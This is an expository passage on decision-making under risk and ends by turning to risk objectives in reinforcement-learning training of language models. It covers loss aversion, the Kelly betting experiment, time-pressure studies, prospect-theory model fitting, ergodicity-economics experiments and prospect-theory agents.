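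In one example, a player needs 14 points and has two choices left. The riskier gamble pays 10 points with probability 60% and otherwise 1, while the safer gamble pays 7 with probability 80% and otherwise 4. Both average 6.4 points. Starting with the safer gamble gives a 76% chance of reaching the goal, compared with 60% for the riskier one. The reference point at the start is 7, the average needed per choice. The safer gamble will probably match it, while the riskier one has a 40% chance of falling 6 points short, so a person who dislikes losses starts with the safer gamble. If it pays only 4, the player needs 10 points from the last choice. Neither gamble can exceed this new reference point, and the player takes the riskier one. Both decisions also maximise the chance of reaching the goal.

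The rule can fail close to the goal. With one choice left and 10 points needed, a sure 9 is useless, but it is a loss of only 1 from a reference point of 10. With the parameter values that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, a person following the rule prefers the sure 9 to a 10% chance of 10, even though only the gamble can reach the goal.

Jarecki and Rieskamp fitted the prospect-theory rule and the optimal model to the five-round games, then used them to predict a separate set of single choices. The prospect-theory rule predicted best for 37 people, the optimal model with some randomness added for 11, and a model that chose at random for the other 11. The support for the rule is weaker than these counts suggest. The single choices were hypothetical and unpaid, with players asked to imagine being partway through a game, and only 56% of these choices matched the best plan. On the paid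 games, the two models fitted about equally well by one standard measure, and the optimal model fitted better by another.

Korn and Bach (2018), in *Heuristic and optimal policy computations in the human brain during sequential decision-making*, found evidence for an even simpler rule. Their participants had to survive for up to five days in each of a series of virtual forests. Each day they could wait and lose one energy point, or forage, which lost them two points if it failed and gained them up to four if it succeeded. The chance of success depended on the day's weather, and the screen showed this chance as a grid in which some squares held food. Participants earned money for a forest only if they still had energy after the fifth day, so the best policy minimises the chance of starving by then.

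The researchers tested 28 people in a scanner and 21 outside it. In both groups, the chance of foraging success on the current day predicted choices better than any other single variable, including the optimal policy and the expected number of points. Its advantage over expected points suggests that people paid more attention to whether they would win than to how much. The optimal policy explained some of the remaining choices, and a version with a five-day horizon explained them better than versions with shorter horizons.

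Following the chance of success is a reasonable shortcut here. In simulations, a forager who relied on it alone starved 15% of the time, and every other simple rule that Korn and Bach considered did worse. But it ignores how much energy is left. Someone with two points on the last day should wait, even if foraging has a 60% chance of success, because waiting leaves one point, which is enough to survive. Someone with one point should forage even at a 10% chance, because waiting means certain starvation.

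The simple rule and the optimal policy led to different actions in 19% of the scanner trials. In these trials, people decided about 0.09 seconds faster when they followed the simple rule. They also took longer to decide when the rule and the policy differed more, which is some evidence that they weighed both. Jarecki and Rieskamp cite the experiment as an example of near-optimal behaviour, but Korn and Bach conclude that people relied mainly on the simple rule.

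### One bet or many

Samuelson's colleague refused one bet but was willing to take a hundred. In 1992 Donald Redelmeier and Amos Tversky reported in *On the Framing of Multiple Prospects* that other people also sometimes reject a single gamble but accept repeated plays of it. Some utility functions allow this, so it alone does not show that people violate expected utility. But Redelmeier and Tversky also found that people tended to judge a gamble on its own when it was singled out from a larger set. Physicians likewise made different choices when considering patients case by case than when considering the broader picture. These findings are harder to reconcile with a utility of total wealth, because describing a gamble separately does not change what a person could end up with.

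Loss aversion offers an explanation. Suppose the colleague weighs each dollar lost 2.5 times as heavily as a dollar gained. One bet that wins $200 or loses $100 then scores ½ · 200 − ½ · 250 = −25, so he refuses it. If he adds up the results of two bets before judging them, he faces a 25% chance of gaining $400, a 50% chance of gaining $100 and a 25% chance of losing $200. Together the two bets score 100 + 50 − 125 = 25, so he accepts them. In fact the colleague refused two bets as well, so he would have to weigh losses at least three times as heavily as gains. With a weight between three and five, he would refuse one or two bets but accept three.

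None of this helps if he judges each bet separately as its result comes in, because a hundred bets then score −2,500. In 1995, Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler called this combination of loss aversion and frequent evaluation "myopic loss aversion" and used it to explain why investors demand such high returns on shares. They estimated that an investor who counts losses a little more than twice as heavily as gains, and reviews the results about once a year, would find shares and bonds equally attractive. A person with myopic loss aversion applies a kinked f to each reward instead of to the whole return.

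Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters tested myopic loss aversion in 1997. In each round, students received some money and could bet any part of it on a lottery that lost the stake with probability two thirds and otherwise won 2.5 times the stake. On average, the lottery gains a sixth of the stake. One group chose a bet and saw the result every round. The other group set the same bet for three rounds at a time and saw only the combined result. Someone who judges each round separately should refuse the lottery if they weigh losses more than 1.25 times as heavily as gains. When three rounds are judged together, this limit rises to about 1.56, because a win in one round can offset losses in the others. Myopic loss aversion therefore predicts larger bets in the second group, whereas an agent with exponential utility would bet the same amount in both. Students who bet round by round staked about half of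 their money, and those who bet for three rounds at a time staked about two thirds.

Michael Haigh and John List repeated the experiment in 2005 and found an even larger difference among professional traders in Chicago than among students. The original design changed two things at once, since the second group saw results less often and also had to commit to its bets for longer. Later experiments separated these changes and produced somewhat different results. Charles Bellemare and colleagues found in 2005 that less frequent feedback was enough to raise bets, while Thomas Langer and Martin Weber found in 2008 that the length of the commitment mattered more.

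Seeing the combined outcomes of several bets can also make them less attractive. In an earlier study, Langer and Weber found this particularly for packages of gambles with a small chance of a large loss. A fixed extra weight on losses cannot explain this result, because offsetting some losses with gains can only improve the score. Prospect theory can explain it because it also assumes that each further dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before.

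The effect may also be weaker outside the laboratory. John Beshears and colleagues (2017) used real investment funds and found that people did not hold more in shares when they were shown combined returns or received results less often. The earlier laboratory effects also disappeared when the researchers changed the distribution of returns or added a delay of several days between the choice and its result. Gneezy and Potters' result therefore shows that how people group outcomes can affect their bets, but not that investors would hold more shares if they checked them less often.

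### Thirty minutes with a favourable coin

In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2017) gave 61 people $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin. They told players that it would land heads 60% of the time. Players could bet any part of their balance on either side and kept whatever they had at the end, up to $250. Most were students of economics or finance, or young professionals at finance firms.

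Although the odds were in their favour, 28% of the players lost almost everything, finishing with less than $2. Another 21% finished with at least $200, which the researchers counted as reaching the maximum. The remaining 51% ended with $75 on average, and the average payout for all players was $91.

The Kelly criterion prescribes betting 20% of the current balance on heads on each flip. In Haghani and Dewey's simulations, players who always staked 10%, 15% or 20% reached the cap about 95% of the time, and their expected payout was just under $240. Players who always staked 5% or 40% reached it about 70% of the time. These figures assume about 300 flips. The participants made only 119 on average, partly because those who had gone bust or reached the cap stopped betting. By a rough calculation, a 20% bettor limited to 119 flips would still reach the cap about two thirds of the time, three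 times as often as the participants did.

The cap makes the Kelly stake too large when a player is close to it. A player with $220 would stake $44 under Kelly, but gains nothing from staking more than $30 because winnings above the cap don't count. With 100 flips left, that player could bet $5 at a time and have about a 97% chance of reaching $250. Players learned the cap only when they placed a bet that could reach it, so early in the game they had to guess it. Haghani and Dewey suggest starting with stakes of 10% or 15% of the player's money and cutting them once the cap is known.

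By that standard, the players' average stake of 15% looks sensible, but they varied it too much. Someone who stakes 15% on every flip for 300 flips would typically turn $25 into about $7,100 if there were no cap. Someone who stakes 5% on four flips out of five and 55% on the fifth has the same average stake, but would typically end with about $7. Eighteen of the 61 players bet their entire balance on a single flip at some point, a bet that loses 40% of the time on heads and 60% on tails.

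A taste for risk does not justify these bets, because even a risk-neutral player wants to keep enough money to use the remaining flips. A player who stakes everything on heads every time needs four wins in a row to reach the cap. This happens 13% of the time, so the strategy pays about $32 on average. Some players said they should raise their stakes after a loss. Most of them had time to recover with moderate bets, though raising the stakes can be right for someone who is behind a target with few rounds left.

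Players also made mistakes unrelated to the size of their bets. Two thirds bet on tails at least once, and 29 did so more than five times. The 13 who chose tails most often were more likely to do so after a run of heads, as if tails were due. Disbelief in the stated odds probably does not explain most of this, since 75% of those who answered the question said they believed the coin favoured heads. Only five players had heard of the Kelly criterion, and betting did not improve as the game went on.

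### A limit on each decision

Limiting the length of the whole game can change which gamble is best, but limiting the time for each decision, say to two seconds instead of thirty, does not, provided the person's goal stays the same. If people choose differently under time pressure, their attitude to risk may have changed, they may be making more random mistakes, or they may have switched to a simpler method of choosing.

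A change in people's aversion to risk can be hard to distinguish from an increase in random choice. Suppose people choose the riskier gamble in 36% of choices when they have plenty of time, and in 40% when they are in a hurry. They may have become less averse to risk, but the share would also rise to 40% if they made about 29% of their choices by tossing a coin and the rest as before.

In two early experiments, Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann (*Tempus fugit*, 2013) found that time pressure did not affect attitudes to risk for gains but made people more averse to risk for losses. When a gamble included both, time pressure made people give more weight to either losses or gains, depending on how the researchers described the gamble. They suggest that people in a hurry focus on their overall chance of breaking even, which amounts to a threshold objective with a target of zero.

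Kirchler, Andersson and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking*, found almost the opposite in four larger experiments. Participants chose between a sure amount and a gamble with equal chances of a larger amount or nothing. The largest possible gain or loss was 100 kronor in Sweden, $5 in the United States and €10 in Austria. Some had to answer within 7 seconds, while others had to wait 7 or 20 seconds before answering. The table shows how often they gambled.

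| Experiment | Gains, forced wait | Gains, 7-second limit | Losses, forced wait | Losses, 7-second limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 200 students | 73.0% | 64.6% | 34.7% | 43.3% |
| United States, 583 adults | 78.8% | 69.0% | 54.0% | 62.8% |
| Austria, 320 students | 52.2% | 45.3% | 44.5% | 52.5% |
| Austria, 606 students | 59.4% | 59.5% | 39.5% | 45.3% |

In the pooled data, people who had to hurry gambled less with gains and more with losses than people who had to wait. Kirchler and colleagues had predicted this because they expected quick, intuitive decisions to follow prospect theory more closely. When they estimated risk attitudes and random error separately, they found that time pressure increased the error, but the difference in risk attitudes remained. Their estimates imply that an even chance of $10 or nothing was worth $4.58 to people in a hurry and $4.72 to people who had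 waited. An even chance of losing $10 or nothing was equivalent to a sure loss of $4.06 for people in a hurry and $4.42 for people who had waited.

Most of this difference may have come from the forced wait, at least for losses. The last Austrian experiment included a third group with no time restriction. With losses, this group gambled 45.4% of the time, almost exactly as often as the group with the 7-second limit, and the two groups' estimated risk attitudes were the same. With gains, the unrestricted group gambled 64.1% of the time, more than either of the others, but its estimated risk attitude did not differ significantly from that of the hurried group. The experiment is therefore better evidence that making people wait reduces gambling with losses than that hurrying them increases it.

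This partly explains the disagreement with Kocher and colleagues, who compared hurried decisions with unrestricted ones. Kirchler and colleagues point out that the earlier experiments had only 176 and 95 participants, allowed 4 seconds per decision, and did not separate risk attitudes from random error. If people normally seek risk when facing losses, random errors would move their choices towards an even split and make them look more cautious. But in an earlier version of their paper, Kocher and colleagues reported that risk seeking for losses turned into risk aversion, and errors that pull every choice equally towards 50% could not move the average past 50%.

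Olschewski and Rieskamp compared all three explanations in *Distinguishing three effects of time pressure on risk taking*, using two experiments with 43 and 60 participants. In the first, each person made the same 120 choices between two gambles under both a 2-second and a 30-second limit per choice. In the second, the researchers based each person's shorter limit on their practice choices, and it averaged about 4 seconds. The share of riskier choices rose slightly under pressure, from 36% to 40% in the first experiment and from 34% to 38% in the second.

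The researchers modelled the value of a gamble as its mean plus a coefficient times its standard deviation. In the first experiment the average coefficient was −0.39, which would make an even chance of 16 or 0 worth 8 − 0.39 · 8 = 4.88. Time pressure had no clear effect on this coefficient in either experiment, but it made choices less consistent with the estimated values. The parameter for random error rose from 0.15 to 0.32 in the first experiment and from 0.26 to 0.36 in the second. The researchers reached the same conclusion with three different models of the errors.

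The second experiment also included choices where one gamble was at least as good as the other in every respect, so it was the right choice whatever a person's attitude to risk. People wrongly chose the riskier gamble in 3.3% of these choices with plenty of time and in 9.7% under time pressure. Wrong choices of the safer gamble also rose, from 16.8% to 22.5%. Less careful decisions would increase both kinds of mistake, but a change in attitude to risk would not.

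Some people may also have changed how they chose. Olschewski and Rieskamp considered strategies in which a person compares the gambles on one outcome at a time, such as the worst, and ignores the rest after finding a clear difference. Under time pressure, the estimated probability that a participant used such a strategy rose from 4% to 23% in the first experiment. In the second it rose from 21% to 38%, but the evidence for an increase was weaker. Most people still seemed to weigh all the outcomes, but less accurately. In a learning task with 99 participants, *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty* found that people in a hurry also relied less on the options' values and repeated their past choices more often.

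Time limits can also distort a study by excluding people who answer too slowly. *Risk, time pressure, and selection effects* found that people differ considerably in how well they cope with time pressure, and that those who answer in time differ from the others in behaviour and personal traits. If a researcher analyses only on-time answers, a change in who answered can look like a change in attitude to risk. This is unlikely to explain Kirchler and colleagues' results, since their participants missed at most about 6% of the choices in any part of the experiments.

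Other studies have not found a consistent effect of time pressure either. Wegier and Spaniol (2015), in *The Effect of Time Pressure on Risky Financial Decisions from Description*, found less risk seeking for losses under time pressure in gambles described to participants, as Kocher and colleagues did. Belli, Carrillat and colleagues, in *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?*, combined 213 effects from 83 papers published between 1981 and 2021. They attribute the conflicting results to differences in the kind of time limit, in how noticeable and severe the bad outcomes are, and in how vulnerable people are to them.

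Time pressure on each decision may matter more when people also have a target to reach, because it can stop them from planning ahead. Korn and Bach cite an experiment by Mehdi Keramati and colleagues in which people under time pressure planned fewer steps ahead in a three-step task. In the earlier example of choosing between a sure point and an even chance of 0 or 2, suppose a player has three rounds left and needs 5 points. A hurried player who takes the sure point twice then needs 3 points in the last round but can win at most 2.

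## Which models describe human choices best?

A person may turn down a gamble because they dislike risk, discount delayed payments, expect to earn more in later rounds, or have misread the options. These explanations are hard to tell apart from a single refusal, so researchers try to separate them by modelling each one and comparing its predictions with many actual choices.

### Fitting a model

People often choose differently when they face the same options twice, so a model needs a choice rule that allows for noise. The usual one is logistic:

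P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ(V_A − V_B)))

V_A and V_B are the model's values for the two options, and θ is the person's sensitivity to the difference between them. At θ = 0 the person chooses each option with probability 1/2, and at a very high θ they almost always choose the option with the higher value.

The likelihood is the probability that a model gives to all the observed choices together. Fitting a model usually means finding the parameters that maximise the likelihood. Suppose someone chooses 100 times between a sure 7 and an even chance of 16 or 0, and takes the gamble 30 times. A risk-neutral model values the gamble at 8, so it cannot predict gambling less than half the time. Its best fit is θ = 0, with a log-likelihood of 100 · log 0.5 = −69.3. A model with adjustable risk aversion can match the 30% exactly, with a log-likelihood of −61.1.

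Extra parameters nearly always improve the fit, even if they only capture chance. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) therefore adds a penalty for each parameter. It equals −2L + k · log n, where L is the log-likelihood, k the number of parameters and n the number of choices, and lower is better. Here the risk-neutral model scores 143.2 and the risk-averse one 131.4. With only ten choices, three of them gambles, the risk-neutral model would score 16.2 and the risk-averse one 16.8, so the ranking would reverse. Other studies report a Bayes factor, which is the ratio of the probabilities that two models give to the data, with each probability averaged over that model's plausible parameter values.

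A model can fit people's choices well even if its parameters do not mean what they appear to mean. Researchers test for this by simulating players with known parameters on the participants' task and checking whether the fitted values match the true ones. They can similarly test a model comparison by checking whether it picks the model that generated the simulated choices. Neither test can show whether real people follow a rule that the researchers did not consider.

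### One refusal, four explanations

Suppose a person can take 8 today or a gamble that pays 16 or 0 in ten days with equal probability, and takes the gamble 27% of the time. Each row of the table describes a person who would choose this way. R is relative risk aversion, which is 0 for a risk-neutral person and 0.5 for one with square-root utility.

| Explanation | R | Daily discount factor | Further earnings expected | Value of the gamble | θ |
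|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild risk aversion | 0.16 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| Discounting | 0 | 0.987 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| Stronger risk aversion, with more rounds to come | 0.5 | 1 | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| Stronger risk aversion, with noisy choices | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.25 |

In the first three rows, the gamble is worth 1 less than the sure 8, so the person chooses it with probability 1/(1 + e) ≈ 27%. In the last row, it is worth 4 less, but the person is only a quarter as sensitive to the difference, so the probability is the same. Repeating this choice a thousand times would therefore not distinguish the four people.

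Other choices would distinguish these explanations. If both options pay on the same day, discounting cannot explain a refusal. Lowering the sure amount to 5 separates risk aversion from noise, because the mildly risk-averse person would then gamble 88% of the time and the person who chooses noisily 44%. To isolate the effect of the horizon, the experimenter can announce that this is the last round and that no more earnings will follow. The person who was expecting another 9 would then gamble only 2% of the time.

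### Prospect theory

In prospect theory, the value of an outcome depends on x, the gain or loss from the person's reference point, which is often what they already have:

v(x) = x^a for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^a for losses

An exponent a below 1 makes people cautious about gains and willing to gamble to avoid losses. The number λ measures loss aversion. Cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, also replaces probabilities by decision weights. They used the function

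w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

Their typical estimates were a = 0.88 and λ = 2.25, with δ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With these values, a 1% chance of a gain counts as 5.5%, a 50% chance as 42% and a 90% chance as 71%.

"Cumulative" means that w applies to the probability of doing at least as well as a given gain, or at least as badly as a given loss. An outcome's weight is the increase in w when that outcome is added to the better gains or the worse losses. For example, four equally likely gains, ordered from lowest to highest, have weights of 0.43, 0.15, 0.13 and 0.29, so the lowest and highest gains count most.

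Samuelson's bet wins $200 or loses $100. The gain has value 200^0.88 = 105.9 and weight 0.421, and the loss has value −2.25 · 100^0.88 = −129.5 and weight 0.454. The total is 44.5 − 58.8 ≈ −14.2, which is as bad as losing about $8 for certain, so the person refuses.

A fixed f(G) can also produce caution about gains and gambling over losses if f is S-shaped around zero. But it cannot explain the results of two experiments that Kahneman and Tversky reported in 1979, in which people made hypothetical choices. They told one group that they had received 1,000 and offered them either a further 500 for certain or an even chance of a further 1,000. They told another group that they had received 2,000 and had to choose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000. Both groups faced the same totals, 1,500 for certain or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. Yet 84% of the first group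 took the sure option and 69% of the second group gambled. A reference point that moves with the initial payment can explain this difference.

In the other experiment, which varied the probabilities, 80% of people preferred a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. If f(0) = 0, the first preference means that f(3,000) > 0.8 · f(4,000). Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25 · f(3,000) > 0.2 · f(4,000), which contradicts the second preference whatever the shape of f. Under cumulative prospect theory with the 1992 parameters, the chance of 4,000 is worth 0.78 times its alternative in the first pair and 1.16 times its alternative in the second, so the theory predicts both majorities.

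In 2021 Joshua Peterson and colleagues ran what was then the largest experiment on risky choice and used machine learning to search for better theories. They found a model that predicted people's choices between described gambles more accurately than existing models, including prospect theory.

### Learning from experience

People often have to choose without being told the probabilities. In *Neural Prediction Errors Reveal a Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement-Learning Process in the Human Brain*, Niv, Edlund and colleagues (2012) studied people learning by trial and error about options that included some with the same mean reward but different variance. People learning this way could become risk-sensitive because they value rewards nonlinearly or because surprises affect their learning nonlinearly. Niv and colleagues' model reflects the second possibility by giving positive and negative prediction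 errors different weights. According to Shen and colleagues, the model's prediction errors closely tracked activity in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward.

Shen and colleagues tested a more flexible version in their investment game. Thirty people played 80 rounds of three decisions each, investing 0, 1, 2 or 3 euros in a fictitious stock each time. Their investments also determined which of seven market states came next. People who always invested 2 or 3 euros would follow a path with an average return of 90 per round. Always investing 0 or 1 led to a path that lost 9.75 on average but varied less. In the last 20 rounds, 17 people mostly followed the high-return path, 6 mostly followed the losing one, and 7 had no clear preference.

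The researchers fitted three learning models. Two were risk-sensitive, and their utility function had the same form as v, with separate exponents and weights for the positive and negative sides.

| Model | Parameters | BIC relative to standard Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Q-learning | 3 | 0 |
| Utility applied to each reward | 7 | −23.10 |
| Utility applied to the prediction error | 6 | −500.14 |

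The large gap between the last two rows is good evidence that the nonlinearity belongs in the learning step, but weaker evidence about risk attitudes, because a nonlinear function of the error also changes the speed of learning. With an exponent of one half, for example, an error of 100 moves the estimate only ten times as far as an error of 1. If people learn quickly from small surprises and slowly from large ones, this model would fit them better even if they didn't care about risk. A task in which some options have fixed but unknown rewards could separate the two explanations, since learning speed affects the estimates for those options only at the start and risk attitude should not affect them at all.

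Most participants' fitted curves were concave for positive errors and convex for negative ones, like prospect theory's value function v. Shen and colleagues describe this as consistent with prospect theory, but inside a learning rule, a curve of this shape distorts probabilities in the opposite direction from the theory's weighting function w. In one of their illustrations, with outcomes of 1 and −1, a 10% chance of the better outcome counts as only 0.5%, whereas under prospect theory a 10% chance of a gain counts as 19%.

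Moeller, Grohn and colleagues (2021), in *An association between prediction errors and risk-seeking*, report behavioural evidence that people seek more risk after a positive prediction error and less after a negative one, as their theory of learning in the basal ganglia predicts. Prospect theory would suggest the reverse if people's expectations served as their reference point.

We can't tell from brain scans which version is right. Shen and colleagues found that the values from their model correlated with activity in several brain regions, while those from standard Q-learning correlated with none. But Wilson and Niv (2015) showed in *Is Model Fitting Necessary for Model-Based fMRI?* that even gross errors in a fitted learning rate barely change the neural results, so a match between a model and brain activity is weak support for the model's exact parameters.

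### Does risk aversion follow the dynamics of wealth?

All the models so far give each person a stable attitude to risk. Ergodicity economics instead predicts that R depends on how wealth changes, with R = 0 (linear utility) when gains are added to wealth and R = 1 (logarithmic utility) when they multiply it. *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles* (2023) notes that an agent that maximises growth can also be described as an expected-utility agent. An experiment must therefore vary how wealth changes to separate the theories.

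Meder and colleagues studied the choices of 18 people in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*. On each of two days, participants started with 1,000 Danish kroner, about $155, and watched how nine images changed their wealth. On one day each image added or subtracted a fixed amount, from −428 to +428 kroner. On the other day each image multiplied their wealth by a fixed factor, from 0.447 to 2.239. Participants then made 312 choices on each day between pairs of images, knowing that each image in the chosen pair was equally likely to be applied to their wealth. They did not see the outcomes, and at the end of the day the researchers picked ten at random and applied them.

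The most likely values of R, the measure of risk aversion, were 0.15 for additive play and 1.15 for multiplicative play. Every participant was more risk-averse in multiplicative play, and the average increase in R was almost exactly 1. A model with the average R fixed at 0 for additive play and 1 for multiplicative play described the choices better than prospect theory or a model with one R per person. Recovery tests on simulated players succeeded.

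A simpler count only partly supports the theory. On each day, linear and logarithmic utility favoured different gambles in 25 of the choices. When gains were multiplicative, participants chose the gamble with the higher expected logarithmic utility in 72% of these, as the theory predicts. When gains were additive, they did so in 49%, although the theory predicts that they would mostly follow linear utility.

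Economists object that expected-utility theory does not require people to judge each choice in isolation. Suppose someone has logarithmic utility for final wealth, has 1,000 now, and firmly expects to earn another 4,000 from additive gambles. They will treat the next small gamble as if they already had 5,000, so an experimenter who assumes their wealth is 1,000 will estimate R = 0.2. If gains multiply instead, later rounds do not affect a logarithmic player's choice, and the estimate is 1. The estimates can therefore shift as predicted even if the person's utility function does not change.

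Meder and colleagues reply that their participants could not plan in this way because they did not know how many choices they would face, which ones would count, or what they had won so far. The researchers also cite calculations by Goldstein, who had proposed the planning explanation. In his setup, looking two choices ahead lowers R only from 1 to 0.98. The stakes also limit how much planning could lower R. No additive gamble had a mean gain above 160.5 kroner, so ten outcomes could add at most 1,605 kroner on average. Even if a player with logarithmic utility and 1,000 kroner counted on gaining the full 1,605, their choices would imply R ≈ 0.4, ignoring the uncertainty of those gains.

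Another concern is that participants could take home only between 0 and 2,000 kroner per day. The floor makes large additive losses less of a deterrent, and the ceiling makes large multiplicative gains less valuable. A risk-neutral player who expected such limits might therefore look more risk-averse with multiplicative gambles than with additive ones.

A much simpler rule would also produce the predicted pattern: rank the images from 1 to 9 and choose the pair with the higher average rank. The additive images were equally spaced in kroner and the multiplicative ones were equally spaced on a logarithmic scale, so this rule makes the same choices as linear utility on the additive day and logarithmic utility on the multiplicative day. It requires no sense of how wealth grows. Participants had to pass a test in which they chose the better of two pairs that shared an image, but they needed only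 the ranking to pass it.

### The 2026 replication

Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, repeated the experiment with a larger sample and addressed some of these criticisms. They registered their analysis in advance and kept the wealth display visible and up to date, showing participants the outcome of each gamble immediately. Participants received real money in proportion to their final wealth in the game. After excluding eight people who had not learned the images well enough, the researchers analysed the choices of the remaining 58, who made 160 choices in each condition.

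All 58 participants had a higher estimated R when gains multiplied. The estimates were also closer to the predicted values of 0 and 1 than to a single value for both conditions, with a Bayes factor above 10³⁶. This number overstates the evidence because the statistical model pulls each person's estimate towards the group average, and the test then treats the 58 estimates as independent. But the effect has now appeared in the same direction in two samples.

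The replication does not rule out the rival explanations. Since every outcome now counted, participants had more reason to think about later rounds than in the original experiment. If they knew roughly when the game would end, logarithmic utility for final wealth would make them look increasingly risk-averse towards the end of the additive session. Skjold and colleagues found the difference between conditions in both halves of the session, which counts against planning as the whole explanation. The images were again spaced fairly evenly in points or on a logarithmic scale, so choosing by average rank would still give mostly the same answers. The simple rules that the researchers tested and rejected were about repeating earlier choices.

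They also found that people who were more risk-averse in one condition tended to be more risk-averse in the other, with a correlation of 0.44. Stable differences between people therefore remain, although the pure growth theory predicts the same R for everyone. Oliver Hulme worked on both experiments, and Ole Peters, a leading advocate of ergodicity economics, co-wrote the replication, so an independent replication would be valuable. It could use unevenly spaced images and test dynamics between additive and multiplicative, like those in *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles*.

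Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2022) found a more limited effect in *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity in timed and non-timed respondents*, which compared people who felt time pressure with people who did not. Time pressure made no difference when gains were additive, but when gains were multiplicative, people who felt it were more likely to choose the option with the highest growth rate.

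### Agents that choose as people do

A designer may want an agent to reproduce human choices, for example to simulate drivers or investors. Maximising the cumulative prospect theory value of the whole return is difficult because neither v nor w splits into a sum with one term per step. With probability weighting, the best policy may also have to be random. Suppose one action gives a 10% chance of 14 and another a 20% chance of 10. With δ = 0.61 and no curvature in v, each is worth 2.61. Tossing a coin to choose between them gives a 5% chance of 14 and a 10% chance of 10, which is worth 2.80 because w heavily overweights small probabilities. An agent that maximises E f(G) never gains from randomising in this way.

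In 2016 L. A. Prashanth and colleagues showed how to estimate the prospect-theory value from experience. Their estimator collects the returns of many episodes, sorts them, and gives each one the decision weight for its rank, as in the example with four equally likely gains. To improve the policy, they change all its parameters slightly at random, estimate the value again, and move the parameters in the direction that seems to increase it. The method needs more episodes when the policy has more parameters, so it is impractical for large neural networks.

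Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the direction of improvement directly. A standard policy-gradient method makes the actions in an episode more likely in proportion to the episode's return. They replace the return by a score. For a gain, the score is

φ(G) = ∫ w′( P(v(G′) > z) ) dz, for z from 0 to v(G)

where G′ is the return of another random episode. Each slice of value counts according to the slope of w at the probability of exceeding that slice. Losses have a matching term with a minus sign. The agent estimates these probabilities by sorting the returns of a separate batch of episodes.

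The number of episodes needed for an accurate gradient grows only with the logarithm of the number of policy parameters. In a gridworld, the method scaled better than the earlier one as the grid grew. Lepel and Barakat prove that the policy approaches a point where small changes bring no improvement, though this need not be the best policy. The proof requires w to have a bounded slope, but the 1992 function is infinitely steep at 0 and 1, so a designer has to flatten its ends. The published pseudocode averages the gradients of the log-probabilities before multiplying by the score. These gradients average to zero under any policy, so a working program must multiply within each episode before averaging, as in the theorem.

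In one test, the agent chose between a sure 2 and an even chance of 5 or 0, and then between a sure loss of 2 and an even chance of losing 5 or nothing. It took the sure gain and gambled on the loss, while an agent with concave exponential utility chose the sure outcome both times. An S-shaped f(G) can reproduce both choices, although Lepel and Barakat say that expected utility cannot. With their exponent of 0.6 and no probability weighting, the sure gain is worth 1.52 and the gamble 1.31, while for losses the gamble is worth more than the sure loss. Testing the agent on pairs of choices like those with 3,000 and 4,000 would show what probability weighting adds.

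### Inferring a risk attitude from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's objective from their observed behaviour. Most methods assume that the person is risk-neutral. In 2017 Anirudha Majumdar and colleagues instead inferred a risk measure along with the costs that a person tries to avoid. They tested the method on ten people in a driving game, where it predicted behaviour better than a risk-neutral model, especially when a crash was possible. Lillian Ratliff and Eric Mazumdar developed a related method based on learning rules like that of Shen and colleagues. It adjusts the parameters of the value function until the model's choices match the observed ones.

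Different combinations of rewards and risk attitudes can explain the same choice. Suppose a driver refuses to overtake when overtaking gives a reward of 2 with probability 99% and otherwise causes a crash. The driver may value the crash at −100 and be risk-averse, with exponential utility and β below about −0.012, or may be risk-neutral and value the crash at −198 or lower. Choices without risk can distinguish these explanations. For example, only the second driver would give up 150 in reward to prevent a crash that was otherwise certain.

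Fitting the wrong family of models to some choices can lead to bad predictions about others. With the 1992 parameters, a person would pay up to about $25.50 to insure against a 1% chance of losing $1,000. A method that assumes exponential utility would fit this choice with β ≈ −0.0017, and would then predict that the person values a 1% chance of winning $1,000 at less than $5. With the 1992 parameters, the person values it at about $37, because they overweight small chances of winning as well as of losing.

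### Predicting choices and endorsing them

An accurate model of human choices is right for predicting what people will do, but an agent that acts on their behalf may need a different objective. An agent that bought insurance using the weights above would pay up to $2,550 to cover 100 such risks one at a time, although the expected losses are only $1,000. Some customers would accept this price for peace of mind, but others would be annoyed to learn that the agent had treated a 1% risk as if it were almost 4%.

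Prospect-theory preferences can also change partway through a plan. Suppose an agent has a 25% chance of reaching a second stage, where it can take a sure 3,000 or an 80% chance of 4,000. At the start, the agent is choosing between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, and it plans to try for the 4,000. If it reaches the second stage and re-evaluates, it takes the 3,000. Someone who wants the agent to act for them has to decide which choice to endorse, and they can't decide this by fitting human data more closely.

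Loss aversion is easier to defend than probability weighting as part of what a person wants, since a loss may hurt more than an equal gain pleases. Overweighting a known probability looks more like a mistake, which many people would want an adviser to correct. Lepel and Barakat treat the utility and weighting functions as given, and warn that learning them from data could reinforce undesirable biases or help someone manipulate users. For example, a company can use a model of how much its customers overweight small chances to advise them or to sell them overpriced lottery tickets.

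## What happens when language models are trained on such objectives?

When a developer trains a language model by reinforcement learning, the model is the policy, the prompt is the starting state and the response is an episode, usually with a single reward at the end. Some researchers want the model to seek risk during training, so that it explores more ways of solving a problem. Others want it to avoid risk, so that if it turned out to have harmful goals, it would not gamble on achieving them.

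### One success in k tries

In mathematics and programming, an automatic checker often gives 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one. A utility function of the return then has no effect. If the model is right with probability p,

E f(G) = f(0) + p · (f(1) − f(0))

so every increasing f gives the same objective, up to scale and a constant. To change what the model learns, the nonlinearity has to act on p.

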